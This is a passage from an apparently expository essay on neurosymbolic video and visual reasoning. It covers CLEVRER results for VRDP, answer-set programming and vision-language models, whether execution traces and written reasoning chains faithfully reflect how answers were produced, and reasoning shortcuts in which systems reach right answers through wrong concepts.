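Ding, Hill and colleagues also found a weakness in CLEVRER. About 47% of its counterfactual questions ask about removing an object that never hit anything, so its removal changes nothing. Of the rest, a system could answer about 45% correctly just by reporting what happened in the video. The remaining questions, roughly 29% of all the counterfactual ones, require a system to work out how events would have changed. On these Aloe scored 59.8%, far above chance but well below its overall 75.6%. *Beyond Perceptual Shortcuts* (2026) draws a similar distinction between "observational" questions, which a model can answer by matching the options to the video,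 and "inferential" ones.

NS-DR simulated every counterfactual from the first frame, so its errors built up even in the easy cases, where the removed object had touched nothing.

### The neurosymbolic replies

One remedy was to replace the neural predictor with an explicit physics engine, as *Dynamic Visual Reasoning by Learning Differentiable Physics Models from Video and Language* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2021) did. The group, which included researchers from the lab, built a system called VRDP that adjusts quantities such as velocity, mass, friction and bounciness until the simulated paths match the video. It first fits each object's initial motion from the frames before any collision, then estimates masses from the collisions. To answer a counterfactual question, it changes the scene and runs the engine again.

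The best version of VRDP scored 93.4% on descriptive, 91.9% on explanatory, 91.4% on predictive and 84.3% on counterfactual questions. It beat Aloe on the last two types, which depend most on physics, but it was trained on labels for objects and their properties. A version that found objects without labels, as Aloe does, scored 75.7% on counterfactual questions, about the same as Aloe, and did worse than Aloe on the other three types. That version still used 1,000 labelled programs. Whether explicit physics beats an end-to-end network therefore depends on how much supervision each receives.

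VRDP's advantage in data efficiency is clearer. With 20% of the training data, it did about as well as other systems with 80%. Ding, Chen and colleagues also tested the systems on a new concept by asking what would happen if an object were much heavier. After fine-tuning on 25 videos, VRDP answered 75.6% of these questions correctly and Aloe 26.7%. VRDP did better because its engine already has a number for mass, so the system only has to connect the word "heavier" with that number and multiply it by five. As with the Concept Learner, VRDP needs less data largely because of knowledge that the designers built in.

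The physical quantities also make VRDP easier to inspect than NS-DR, since a person can look up an object's estimated speed. Ding, Chen and colleagues call the system "fully transparent". But if an object never collides, the video contains no information about its mass, and VRDP fills in a default value. A reader of the trace could easily mistake this default for an estimate.

Another remedy was to simulate less. Ishay, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Think before You Simulate*, used answer-set programming, in which a programmer writes logical rules and a solver works out what follows from them. The rules determine which objects could be affected by removing another, and from what moment. In one example, a cyan object hits a green one, which then hits a blue one, and later a purple object hits the cyan one. Removing the blue object affects only the green one, and only after the two would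 have collided. The system can therefore take the purple and cyan objects' paths from the video, whereas a simulation from the first frame drifted so far that it missed the collision between them.

A simple version of this method raised NS-DR's counterfactual accuracy from 42.2% to 78.3% without changing its vision or physics. All the gain came from options that the rules could settle from the video, where accuracy rose from 75.3% to 95.1%. Accuracy on the remaining options stayed at 71.8%. The simple version can be wrong, because an object that avoids one collision may cause another. With the blue object gone, for instance, the green one might hit the cyan one again and knock it out of the purple one's way.

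The full method raised VRDP's counterfactual accuracy from 84.3% to 87.8%. Adding better object tracking and a simple new simulator brought the system to 96.5%, 98.8%, 92.3% and 90.7% on the four question types. The best end-to-end rival in the comparison, a successor to Aloe called ODDN-Aloe, scored 95.8%, 97.0%, 91.8% and 80.1%.

This is the strongest evidence from CLEVRER for explicit reasoning, because a few readable rules account for most of NS-DR's improvement. Ishay and colleagues also say they improved some of the modules because they could interpret the computation. That supports Kohli's claim about debugging, although the people debugging were experts on the system.

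### General vision-language models

More recent work has tested general-purpose vision-language models, which can answer questions about many kinds of images and video. Older models did badly. *Video Active Perception* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested two models released in 2024, giving them five frames per video. GPT-4o answered 24.1% of counterfactual questions correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 10.6%.

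A group at Tsinghua University tested newer models and built two systems that add explicit simulation to Gemini-3-Flash. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMind*, published the first system in August 2026, and Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Asking the World*, followed with the second in September. Both papers use 1,000 validation videos and leave out descriptive questions, so the scores are only roughly comparable with the earlier ones:

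| System | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash without the video | 27.0 | 24.7 | 10.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 50.3 | 42.7 | 16.6 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 60.9 | 61.8 | 25.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.2 | 85.7 | 51.3 |
| PhysMind | 77.0 | 67.0 | 70.6 |
| Asking the World | 83.9 | 88.6 | 75.2 |

GPT-5.5 scored higher than NS-DR on predictive and counterfactual questions, although the researchers gave it no CLEVRER training and only eight frames per video (the Gemini models received the whole video). It still scored far below VRDP and Aloe on counterfactual questions. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so these scores probably understate what general models can do now.

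Training a model on CLEVRER can also raise its score for reasons unrelated to the video. In *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video—Language Models About Time?* (October 2026), Sadhu and Cooper used reinforcement learning to train four small open models: Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-4B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B. They tested the models on 105 counterfactual questions, each with one right option.

After training, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy with the video rose from 37.1% to 41.9%, a difference that could easily be chance in so small a test. Its accuracy without the video rose from 17.1% to 27.6%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model may simply have learned to answer in the required format. Its accuracy on a separate test with real videos fell from 70.7% to 44.0%. Qwen3-VL-4B, by contrast, became better at using the order of the frames, scoring 35.2% with frames in the right order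 and 22.9% with shuffled frames. These results don't show what much larger models learn from such training.

The two Tsinghua systems return to a design close to the lab's original. PhysMind reconstructs the objects in three dimensions, estimates their friction, bounciness and relative masses, and then continues or edits the simulation to suit the question. In Asking the World, the language model also decides which objects and materials to simulate, compares the result with the video and revises the simulation. This partly answers DeepMind's charge of brittleness, because nobody has to rewrite the reasoning rules for each task, though people still had to build the simulator and its range of materials. Asking the World scored 70.6% on ContPhy, a test with fluids, ropes and cloth, compared with 67.0% for GPT-5.5, but did worse than GPT-5.5 on the counterfactual questions.

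In NS-DR, the program's last operation produces the answer, whereas PhysMind gives the video, the question and a summary of the simulation to a vision-language model, which produces the answer. This difference matters for interpretability because a person can inspect PhysMind's simulation, but the model could still give an answer that does not follow from it.

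## Does a readable program show the real reasons for an answer?

PhysMind's answer may not follow from its simulation, but in the lab's earlier systems the program itself produces the answer. If each symbol in that program also represents the concept it is named after, the execution trace should be a faithful explanation, meaning it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

### Failures in the Concept Learner's traces

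Mao and colleagues published several of the Concept Learner's traces, including some failures. One question was about the colour of the big box to the left of a blue metal cylinder. The first operation, a filter for blue metal cylinders, returned nothing, and the system stopped. The researchers then checked how the system had classified the cylinder and found that it had the colour and shape right but had mistaken the metal for rubber. This is the kind of debugging Kohli had in mind. The trace showed which operation failed and the lookup showed which property was wrong, but neither explains why the network made that mistake.

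In one trace, the system answered a question about a photograph correctly but had selected a dish instead of the cake. Anyone who checked only the answer would have missed this mistake, so the example supports Cox's claim that users can check whether a right answer has the right reasons. But a person could not have found the mistake from the program alone, without seeing which object the system had selected and comparing it with the photograph.

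An error is harder to notice when the detector misses an object altogether. In a scene from the video game Minecraft, it missed a pig behind a tree. The executor works only with the objects it receives, so the answer can be wrong even if every later step is correct.

The program itself can also be wrong. Suppose the question is about the red object left of the sphere, but the parser writes a program for the red object left of the cube. If the same red object is to the left of both, the answer will be right. Mao and colleagues call such programs "spurious". They can slip into the later stage of training, which uses every program that gives the right answer. To suppress them, the researchers weighted each program by the probability that the parser already gave it:

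$$\ell = \sum_{p \in Q} w_p \cdot \left(-\log \Pr[p]\right), \qquad w_p = \Pr[p]$$

Here $Q$ is the set of programs that give the right answer, and training treats the weight $w_p$ as a fixed number. A program with a probability of 0.6 therefore counts six times as much as one with a probability of 0.1. The correct translation works in every scene, while the spurious one fails whenever the two descriptions pick out different objects, so over many scenes the correct translation becomes more probable than the spurious one.

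This seems to have worked. When Mao and colleagues ran the trained parser's programs on correct descriptions of the objects, over 99.9% gave the right answer. The test would miss an incorrect program that happened to give the right answer for its scene, but a parser that regularly mistranslated questions would have produced wrong answers in other scenes.

A spurious program still shows the system's actual reason for its answer, even though that reason is bad. The system did look to the left of the cube, and a reader can see that by comparing the program with the question.

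### Programs that run and explanations that a model writes

NS-VQA and the Concept Learner are designed so that the program produces the answer. If someone changes Filter(Red) to Filter(Green), the executor will use the green objects instead.

The Concept Learner's soft masks complicate this slightly. Suppose three objects each have a 0.3 probability of being red. Count adds these up to 0.9, which is closest to one, even though each object is probably not red. A trace that listed only the likely red objects would be empty, so it would not explain the answer. Such cases should be rare when the concepts are accurate, and Mao and colleagues note that the executor can switch to yes-or-no decisions after training.

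Some other neurosymbolic systems do not run a readable program to produce their answers. One method, semantic loss, penalises a network during training when its outputs break a rule. The trained network then answers without using the rule, so the rule does not show how it reached a particular answer.

The premise also doesn't automatically hold for a model that writes out its reasoning. In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) tested small video models with two to three billion parameters. They trained the models to write a chain of steps before answering. Each step contained a smaller question, its answer, and a box marking the evidence in certain frames. For CLEVRER, they made the training chains by running the dataset's own programs on the true scenes. For NExT-QA, a set of questions about real videos, a larger model wrote the chains after seeing the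 correct answers.

The researchers then ran each trained model again with the cited regions blacked out, and once more with boxes of the same size blacked out at random places in the same frames. If an answer depends on the cited evidence, removing that evidence should change the answer more often than removing something else. They also tried blacking out the objects named in the NExT-QA chains in every frame. The table gives the share of correct answers that became wrong:

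| Regions blacked out | Cited evidence | Random regions of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER, cited boxes | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| NExT-QA, cited boxes | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| NExT-QA, named objects in every frame | 10.2% | 5.5% |

On NExT-QA, the cited boxes made almost no difference. Yet they would have passed the usual check, which tests only whether a box is in the right place. About 60% of them matched the position from a separate object detector, compared with less than 20% of random boxes.

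This doesn't prove that the models ignored their evidence. The chains typically cited two frames, but the named objects were visible in about 14 of the 16, so a model could have found the same information in other frames. Completely removing the objects had a larger effect, which fits this explanation.

The CLEVRER result is also weaker than it looks because models that wrote no chain depended on the same evidence. A chain can therefore mention relevant regions without having produced the answer. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy did not test whether altering a chain's text changes the answer.

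The CLEVRER chains derive from the same kind of program that NS-DR runs to get its answer, but the video model has only learned to write text that resembles the record of such a run. When it answers, it still has the question and the video, and can use either without following the steps it wrote. A written chain may be faithful, but someone has to test that for each model, whereas the executor guarantees it for the symbolic part of a hybrid.

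### Right answers from wrong concepts

The other premise, that the symbols' meanings correspond to their names, is much less secure. A neurosymbolic system can give the right answers with the wrong concepts, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines this as a case where the system fits the training answers as well as possible, but its concepts do not match the true facts. More data of the same kind will not necessarily help, because the system already gets the answers right.

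The main example is a self-driving car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". During training, the car learns only whether it should have stopped. If its network reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian, the car still stops at the right times. But *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the car stops for a pedestrian, its trace will wrongly give a red light as the reason. The mistake becomes dangerous if engineers reuse the concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance might then drive on when there are people in the road.

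The 2023 paper also gives a formula for the number of ways in which concepts can fit the answers:

$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\left\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\right\}$$

Here $g$ stands for the true facts of a scene, $\alpha$ is a mapping from those facts to the concepts the network reports, and $\beta$ is the rule that turns concepts into an action. The formula counts the mappings that always lead to the right action. One of them is the intended one, and the rest are shortcuts.

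The numbers for the car below are a derivation from this formula, not figures from either paper. They assume that all four possible situations occur in training and that the network may map them to concepts in any way:

| True situation | Right action | Reports that lead to this action | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | neither | 1 |
| Pedestrian only | stop | pedestrian, red light, or both | 3 |
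| Red light only | stop | pedestrian, red light, or both | 3 |
| Both | stop | pedestrian, red light, or both | 3 |

Multiplying the choices shows that 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 of the 256 possible mappings get every action right, but only one of the 27 is intended.

If each detector can respond only to its own fact, however, the intended mapping is the only one that makes the car act correctly in every case. When neither a pedestrian nor a red light is present, the car must go, so both detectors must stay off. When there is only a pedestrian, the red-light detector is still off, so the pedestrian detector must come on to make the car stop. By the same reasoning, the red-light detector must come on when there is a red light.

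Marconato and colleagues identify four conditions that determine how many shortcuts exist, and the car can illustrate each:

- The rule matters because it can treat different situations alike. If each of the four situations required a different action, only the intended mapping would remain.
- The training data may leave out informative cases. If pedestrians and red lights always appeared together, even detectors restricted to their own facts would have three possible mappings, and in two of them one detector would never come on.
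- The training objective can demand more than right answers. If the system also had to report a different combination of concepts for each situation, 6 of the 27 mappings would remain, including the one that swaps pedestrians and red lights.
- The network's architecture determines which mappings it can learn, as the separate detectors show.

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case. A system sees three handwritten digits and learns only that the first two must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by reading every digit as zero. Its trace would then be 0 + 0 = 0, which is correct arithmetic but has nothing to do with the images.

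### Does this affect the Concept Learner?

The driving rule leaves the concepts ambiguous because several of them lead to the same action. This is probably not much of a problem on ordinary CLEVR scenes, because CLEVR questions ask about most concepts almost directly. If the question is "What is the shape of the red object?" and the right answer is "cube", a system that confuses cubes with spheres will get it wrong. The Concept Learner's training began with simple questions like this one.

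Besides the 99% accuracy in classifying objects, Mao and colleagues reported that their system averaged 98.7% on simple counting questions such as "How many red objects are there?" IEP, the neural-module system from Cox's slides, averaged 90.6%. These direct tests are better evidence of what the concepts mean than accuracy on long questions, where a mistake might not affect the answer.

The exceptions are consistent with the theory. The system was weaker on spatial relations, which CLEVR's questions do not test directly. The lab's own system also used a reasoning shortcut, telling shapes apart by colour after it was trained on scenes with restricted colours.

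For photographs, Mao and colleagues show examples of the learned concepts but give no comparable accuracy figures. The mistaken dish is a reason for caution about the results on photographs.

### Remedies and their costs

The obvious remedy is to label the concepts as well as the answers, but part of the Concept Learner's appeal was that it learned concepts without such labels. Marconato and colleagues explain that, in the worst case, ruling out every shortcut would require labels for every combination of concepts.

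A cheaper method uses prototypes. The network converts a few labelled examples of each concept into vectors and averages them, then classifies new inputs by the nearest average. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added prototypes to DeepProbLog, a system that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic. They measured concept quality with the F1 score, which falls if a system reports a concept wrongly or misses it:

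| Task | Labelled images | F1 without prototypes | F1 with prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding handwritten digits | one per digit | 4% | 96% |
| Finding patterns in coloured shapes | one per concept | 25% | 94% |
| Explaining driving decisions from real images | 126 in total | 8% | 16% |

The results on the artificial tasks are impressive, especially since DeepProbLog scored only 1% on the digits even with every image of a 4 or a 9 labelled. But the method needs labelled examples of every concept. On the coloured shapes, its score fell from 94% to 65% when one concept had no labelled example, and to 42% when two had none.

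On the driving images, each of the 126 labels covered 21 yes-or-no properties, and the concepts were still poor. The spread around each score was also larger than the improvement. Prototypes work best when examples of a concept form a clear cluster, and digits do this more readily than street scenes.

Another remedy is to train the system on a second task that uses the same concepts. Suppose the car also has to follow the ambulance's rule, which in an emergency requires stopping only for pedestrians. If the system knows when there is an emergency and trains on all four situations under both rules, the formula leaves 4 of the original 27 mappings, three of which are shortcuts. With these shortcuts, the system can no longer confuse a lone pedestrian with a lone red light, but it can still get wrong whether a red light accompanies a pedestrian. Someone also has to find a suitable second task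 and collect the right answers for it.

Separate detectors are very effective in the derivation, but they are harder to build for a real street, where the system must first isolate each pedestrian and traffic light. Marconato and colleagues note that the tools for doing this can introduce their own errors. The Concept Learner's object detector helps isolate objects in CLEVR, but the network also receives features of the whole image, so its judgment of one object could still depend on something elsewhere in the image.

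If the shortcuts cannot be removed, a system can at least warn its users. A method called bears makes this possible without concept labels. It trains several concept networks, usually five to ten, and encourages them to find different mappings that fit the answers. One network might report every hazard as a red light and another as a pedestrian. The car would stop in both cases, but the disagreement would show that neither concept is reliable.

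### What a person can do with a trace

Marra and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a 2026 workshop, take a position between Cox's and the critics'. They consider neurosymbolic systems typically interpretable by design if the symbolic reasoning is not too complex and the symbols have the same meaning in the neural and symbolic parts. CLEVR programs meet the first condition, since they are at most nine levels deep once consecutive filters are merged. Researchers have to check the second condition for each system.

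Marra and colleagues write that even when both conditions hold, such explanations are faithful to the symbolic computation but do not explain how the network produced its symbols. This seems right, and it limits Cox's claim more than Kohli's. A trace can show that the system answered "sphere" because it had classified object 2 as red and spherical. To find out why it classified the object that way, researchers need other methods, such as tracing the circuits inside the network. Few people would want to know that for a question about coloured blocks, but in a photograph or a street scene, recognising the objects may be most of the problem, and the trace starts only after the network has recognised them.

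Marra and colleagues also say that users can improve the system's predictions by correcting errors in a trace, but their paper doesn't test this with users. The Concept Learner's published examples don't test it either, because the system's designers diagnosed the errors. An ordinary user would first have to suspect an error, which is difficult when the answer about the cake is correct or the car has stopped as it should.
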